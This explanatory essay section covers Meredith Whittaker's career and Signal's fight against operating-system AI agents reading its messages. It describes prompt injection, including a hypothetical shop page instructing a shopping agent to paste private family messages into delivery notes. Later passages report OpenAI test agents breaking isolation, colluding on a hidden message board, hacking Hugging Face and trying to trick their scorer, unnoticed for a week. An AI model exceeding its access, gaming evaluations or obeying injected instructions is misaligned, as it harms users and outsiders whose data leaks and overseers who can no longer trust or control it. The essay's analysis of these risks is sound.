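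The reply is that someone still has to train the next model. Training an open model takes the same costly chips and data as training a closed one, so the leading open models come from well-funded companies. Chinese companies publish several of the strongest, and the US government restricts their access to Nvidia's most advanced chips. Whittaker named to Congress the cloud companies that rent computing infrastructure to the rest of the industry. These companies can also profit from open models by renting out the computers that run them.

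Open weights therefore spread the power to use AI much further than the power to develop it. Widder and colleagues are right about development, but their conclusion probably understates the bargaining power that users gain. Users keep that power only if companies continue to release weights. If companies stopped, people could keep the models they had downloaded, but those models would fall further behind each month.

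### Military AI and the Federal Trade Commission

In 2024 Whittaker also worked with West and Heidy Khlaaf, now AI Now's chief AI scientist, on research into military uses of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. Whittaker had encountered an earlier case in Project Maven, which adapted Google's general-purpose software to drone footage.

Khlaaf has since criticized technology companies that present military work as a defence of civilization. In a passage reproduced in the AI Now Institute's *Big Tech Enters the War Business*, she calls this "simply a cover" for concentrating more power and funding. "Simply" goes too far, because executives may sincerely believe that their country needs the technology, but the contracts bring their companies money and influence either way.

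The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, had already appointed Whittaker, West and Amba Kak, also of AI Now, as advisers in November 2021. A conference biography from that period gives Whittaker's title as Senior Advisor on AI to the agency's chair. According to InfluenceWatch, the three belonged to an informal AI strategy group that later disbanded. Because the group only gave advice, it is hard to link Whittaker to any particular FTC decision.

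The appointments drew a complaint similar to Whittaker's own about research. The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, wrote that AI Now and other groups funded by eBay founder Pierre Omidyar had used their influence to place people at the Biden administration's regulatory agencies. Omidyar's foundations have no cloud business to protect, but they also choose which research to fund, and AI Now still depends on donors even though it is independent of companies.

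Whittaker no longer runs the AI Now Institute, but it still listed her as its Chief Advisor in late November 2026. West and Kak are its co-executive directors, and Kak has sat on Signal's board since July 2023.

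## Signal, surveillance and AI agents, 2022 to 2026

Whittaker has been president of the Signal Foundation since September 2022. The foundation runs Signal, a free app for messages and calls that only the people in a conversation can read or hear. She explains the foundation's product decisions and argues in public with the governments and technology companies that could weaken it. She has said that Signal would leave the European Union rather than obey a law that made it compromise its encryption, according to The Next Web's *Signal’s Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots ‘are not your friends’*.

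Signal has an estimated 40 to 70 million users, according to *Executiva que comanda o Signal contesta previsões de 'apocalipse de IA'* (Mohan, 2026), a BBC interview with Whittaker published in Portuguese. WhatsApp, which has more than two billion users, uses the encryption that Signal developed, so Signal's technical choices affect far more people than use Signal itself.

Signal also keeps very little data. In a post about a federal grand jury subpoena, Signal (2026) reported that the jury had asked when the owners of 37 phone numbers opened their accounts and last connected. Seven of the numbers had no account, and Signal had nothing for the relevant period on another 24. It handed over what it had on the remaining six. It could not have supplied anyone's messages, contacts or groups, because it does not have them.

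### Personal data and AI

Whittaker argues that AI grew out of the business of collecting personal data. Companies such as Google and Meta gave away services, recorded how people used them and sold advertising based on what they learned. This left them with the data and computing power that AI turned out to need. She had already studied this concentration of resources at AI Now. In a Slate interview quoted in Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, she described AI as statistical systems trained on data "gathered through surveillance, or some variant of the surveillance business model".

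She also thinks AI extends that business, because a company can use a model to draw new conclusions from the data it holds, which gives it a reason to collect more. She said privacy and AI are "often two sides of the same coin" in an interview for the World Economic Forum's *Privacy is ‘the most valuable right of all’, says Signal’s president*.

Her historical account fits advertising and recommendation systems better than chatbots. Language models learned mostly from web pages, books and code. Developers often took this material without asking, but taking it is different from tracking what people do. OpenAI and Anthropic had no advertising business when they trained their first models.

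The claim that AI extends data collection has better support. The digital rights group EFF found that, by default, Google stored what people did in its Gemini assistant, let human reviewers see it and used it to train its products. Whittaker also warns that chatbots "are not your friends", partly because people may tell them more than they would type into a search engine.

### How an agent gets around encryption

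End-to-end encryption protects a message as it travels between devices. The sender's phone scrambles the text, Signal's servers pass on the scrambled version, and only the recipient's phone can unscramble it. The app then shows the decrypted text on the screen so the recipient can read it, and encryption no longer protects it there. In 2025 a US official using Signal accidentally shared plans for a military attack with a journalist. The encryption worked as designed, since the journalist was one of the recipients.

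An AI agent built into a phone's operating system can read what is on the screen. Google calls this feature "Intelligent Screen Context" and Apple calls one of its versions "Onscreen Awareness", according to Klosowski's *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents* (2026). The agent may then save the text in a database on the phone or send it to a company's server. Signal has no control over that copy, which may still exist after a disappearing message is gone from the app. One person's agent can also expose everyone else's messages in the chat, including those of people who don't use AI.

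Attackers could then obtain the text by prompt injection, hiding instructions in a web page or other material that the agent reads. A language model processes its user's request and the page as one stream of text and cannot reliably separate the user's instructions from an attacker's. An agent that can read messages and use the internet might therefore follow a stranger's instruction to send the messages out. Whittaker told Beatrice Nolan (2025), in *Signal’s president warns AI agents are a threat to the internet’s security*, that an agent's access to Signal "really nullifies our reason for being".

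Part of this has apparently already happened. *Signal blocks Apple, Google AI screenshotting in response to ‘existential threat’* (Starks, 2026) noted reports in November 2026 that Meta's agent Muse had been able to open and read Signal messages. Theft by prompt injection still seems to be a prediction, though Whittaker considers it the most likely first attack on encrypted messaging.

Her most detailed example came from Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division. He had predicted that the company's Copilot assistant would do people's Christmas shopping by following family group chats to find out who wanted what. In a 2026 interview with Bloomberg, Whittaker listed what Copilot would need to do this. This report derived the reasons and risks in the table from the task itself.

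| Access | Why the agent needs it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Credit card | To pay | It pays a fraudulent shop |
| Browser | To find and order presents | It obeys instructions hidden in a web page |
| Signal | To learn what relatives want | Copies of their messages leave the app |
| Permission to message her siblings | To ask about sizes or ideas | It sends something she has not seen |
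| Home address | To arrange delivery | It tells a stranger where she lives |
| Calendar | To choose a delivery date | It reveals when nobody is at home |

Most of these are harmless on their own. Any online shop has its customers' addresses and card numbers. It is dangerous to give all six to one program that also reads web pages written by strangers. A dishonest shop could hide an instruction on its site for the agent to paste the family's recent messages into the delivery notes, and the agent would have both the messages and a way to send them.

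Whittaker called this access "a kind of a backdoor" into Signal. A backdoor is normally a way in that the user has not agreed to. The word therefore fits the siblings in her example, who have agreed to nothing, better than it fits the person who asked Copilot to shop, who has agreed to something. People have always been able to photograph a message or read it aloud to a friend, but an agent that reads every chat copies far more than a person would.

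The agent could also do the shopping with much less access. The user could type in a list of presents for the agent to find, then approve each purchase. This would be less convenient, and Microsoft is selling convenience, but the agent would not need access to Signal.

### Signal's blocks and the companies' replies

In May 2025, Signal blocked Recall from capturing its Windows app. Recall is a Windows 11 feature that takes a screenshot every few seconds and turns the text into a searchable database on the computer. On 20 November 2026, Signal announced similar protection for phones, turned on by default.

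Signal blocks AI assistants differently on iPhones and Android phones, as Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Signal blocks AI assistants from peeking at your private messages*. On iOS 27, Apple's current iPhone system, a setting called "Block Siri AI" blocks all screenshots inside the app. On Android, Signal turns on its existing "Screen security" setting only when it detects an assistant trying to read the screen. When Pogorelec took a screenshot, it showed a white page with Signal's logo. Users can turn the protection off to allow screenshots, after a warning that this may expose their contacts' messages as well as their own.

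Signal calls the protections "incomplete", according to Reuters' *Signal Restricts Screenshots To Block Gemini, Siri AI From Reading Messages* (2026). An agent might still get messages from files stored on a device. The Android block works only where Signal can detect the assistant. Signal cannot reliably block screenshots on a Mac, so it tells Mac users to exclude the app by hand in Siri's settings. One user's settings also cannot protect a conversation if somebody else in it has switched the block off.

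Whittaker compared the operating systems of Apple, Google and Microsoft to "the oceans in which Signal, and other applications, must swim". Signal wants the three companies to give every app a documented way to keep AI out of its screen content, files and notifications without making the app worse for its users. It also wants them to stop other companies' agents from taking app data without consent, and to publish clearer documentation. Signal's developers spent months investigating iOS and Android to find out what happens to an app's data.

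None of the three has publicly answered these requests in any detail. Smalley (2026) reported in *Signal blocks screenshots by Apple, Google operating systems to protect data* that Google and Microsoft declined to comment and Apple did not immediately reply. The companies generally say that they protect the data their assistants use. Google says in *Android’s Agentic Future* that users can control what they share with Gemini, and that protected areas of the phone and the cloud safeguard the data behind its proactive features. According to Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy*, Apple says its cloud servers do not retain user data and that outside researchers can inspect them.

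If those systems work as described, they address much of the worry about company servers. They protect less against prompt injection, because an attacker can trick an agent into sending out data that its maker stores securely. Signal replies that the companies still decide what protection to offer, and an app has no say. That complaint is fair, and a documented way for apps to opt out seems a modest request. The companies would have to design it carefully, though, so that it doesn't block the software that reads the screen aloud for some blind people.

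Whittaker told Nolan that companies have spent so much on AI infrastructure that they must keep investors excited, which leads to "reckless deployments that bypass security teams". She gave no example of a company bypassing its security team. She also said that "no one wants AI in their messaging app", but Nolan found some interest in translation and summaries. Meta, which has added AI to WhatsApp, says its assistant cannot read messages unless users send them to it.

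Moxie Marlinspike, who created Signal and designed its encryption, has tried to make AI private too. Only the user can read conversations with his chatbot, Confer, according to Constantin (2026), in *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’*. He compares an ordinary chatbot to "a huge group chat", because the company stores conversations for training and analysis. He thinks the large AI companies could also build a private service.

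If Confer works as its creator says, a chatbot doesn't have to collect its users' data, and the link Whittaker draws between AI and surveillance is partly the result of a business choice. But Confer only answers what people type into it. An agent that shops, reads messages and sends them is still dangerous, because it must pass some information to outsiders to do its job.

### Whether agents are reliable enough

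In December 2025, Whittaker and Udbhav Tiwari, Signal's vice-president of strategy and global affairs, warned about AI agents at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference in Germany. hapticpaper's *Signal leaders warn agentic AI is an insecure, unreliable surveillance risk* (2026) summarizes their talk. Much of it concerned the broad, lasting access described above, which gives malware and prompt injection a single target. They also argued that agents make too many mistakes to be trusted with long tasks.

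The reasoning depends on how errors compound. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and one mistake ruins the task, it completes *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ. At 95% accuracy per step, it completes ten steps about 60% of the time and thirty steps about 21% of the time. To complete ten steps 95% of the time, it would need about 99.5% accuracy per step.

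The arithmetic is correct, but a mistake often doesn't ruin the task. An agent writing software can run the program, detect a failure and try again. If it catches and repairs four out of five mistakes, its effective accuracy per step rises from 95% to 99%. Ten steps then succeed about 90% of the time instead of 60%, and thirty steps about 74%.

An agent doing Christmas shopping has less chance to correct its mistakes. It can return a jumper, but it cannot unsend a private message, and it has no equivalent of a failed software test to show that it sent the wrong one. Prompt injection is even harder to correct, because an agent that has accepted a false instruction sees no error. The reliability argument is therefore weak for tasks that the agent can check and undo, and fairly strong for the ones that worry Signal most.

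### The dispute over catastrophic risk

Whittaker thinks that warnings about AI wiping out or overpowering humanity distract from harms like these. In 2023 she disagreed publicly about this with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google to speak freely about AI's dangers. Hinton told CNN that the concerns of Timnit Gebru, the researcher Google had fired, were not as existentially serious as his own. Whittaker replied in Fast Company that AI was already harming people, above all Black people, women, disabled people and workers in insecure jobs, and that those harms were existential for them. She also complained that Hinton had not stood up for Gebru and others when they took risks inside Google.

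Hinton used "existential" to mean a threat to humanity as a whole, while Whittaker used it to mean a threat to the lives and livelihoods of particular people. Her complaint about Hinton's record may be justified, but it does not affect whether he is right about the future. An AI system that harmed everybody would also harm the people she wants to protect.

That year she was already comparing such fears to ghost stories, in a remark quoted by OODA Loop. She still held this view in October 2026, when she told the BBC that the idea of AI turning against humanity had no scientific basis. Acento's *'Historias fantasmales sin base científica'* (2026), a Spanish version of the interview, also reports that she called the risk "very real" but located it elsewhere.

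Whittaker considers careless use the more immediate danger. She cited a CNN report that a chatbot used by US intelligence had invented information about a Chinese ship supposedly carrying nuclear material, and that the United States had prepared a military response. She said a system that nearly caused a war could not be called superintelligent. If the report is accurate, it supports her warning and suggests that AI could contribute to a catastrophe without being superintelligent, but it is little evidence of what more capable systems might do.

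The best evidence against her came from an incident that summer. OpenAI was testing AI agents on hacking tasks when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack that lasted several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorized message board. Two of the investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for the safety group Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI did not pay them but gave them about $400,000 worth of access to its models.

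About 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports that many had been trying to trick the scorer into passing them on impossible challenges. OpenAI did not discover the breach until a week later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

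Many researchers who fear losing control of AI expect systems to pursue a goal by means nobody intended and to evade the people who should stop them, even if the systems don't hate humans. These agents showed no sign of wanting to harm humanity, but they did pursue a goal by unintended means, and they went unnoticed long enough to make evasion look plausible. This gives the fear some scientific basis, so Whittaker's statement to the BBC was too strong.

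A hacked website is still far from human extinction, and OpenAI's failure to isolate or watch the agents properly is the kind of carelessness Whittaker says people should worry about. But the agents kept up a complicated attack for several days, which suggests errors do not always stop them from carrying out long tasks.

Some critics go further and suspect that companies talk about doom to make their products look powerful. The linguist Emily Bender called it a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" in remarks reproduced in the Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Companies gain from looking powerful, but this explains their staff's behaviour less well. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". He said that executives expressed more fear in private than in public,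 and two colleagues who stayed at Anthropic backed his predictions, according to TechCentral.ie's *So, we’re back to ‘AI killing us all’*. Coxon could be sincere and still wrong, but he was unlikely to be promoting a company he had just left and denounced.

The two camps could agree on much in practice. Anyone who fears losing control of AI has a reason to share Whittaker's objection to agents with broad access to people's accounts. The camps are more likely to disagree about monitoring, since AI companies look for dangerous uses partly by inspecting what people type. Marlinspike told the economist Tyler Cowen, in Conversations with Tyler's *Moxie Marlinspike on Cryptography, Privacy, and Mass Surveillance* (2026), that companies should watch the models instead of the users. He suggested training narrow models that each detect one kind of bad behaviour in a general model. This approach would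 protect privacy better and might have caught the Hugging Face agents sooner, but it would probably miss a person who used a well-behaved model for a harmful purpose that looked innocent.
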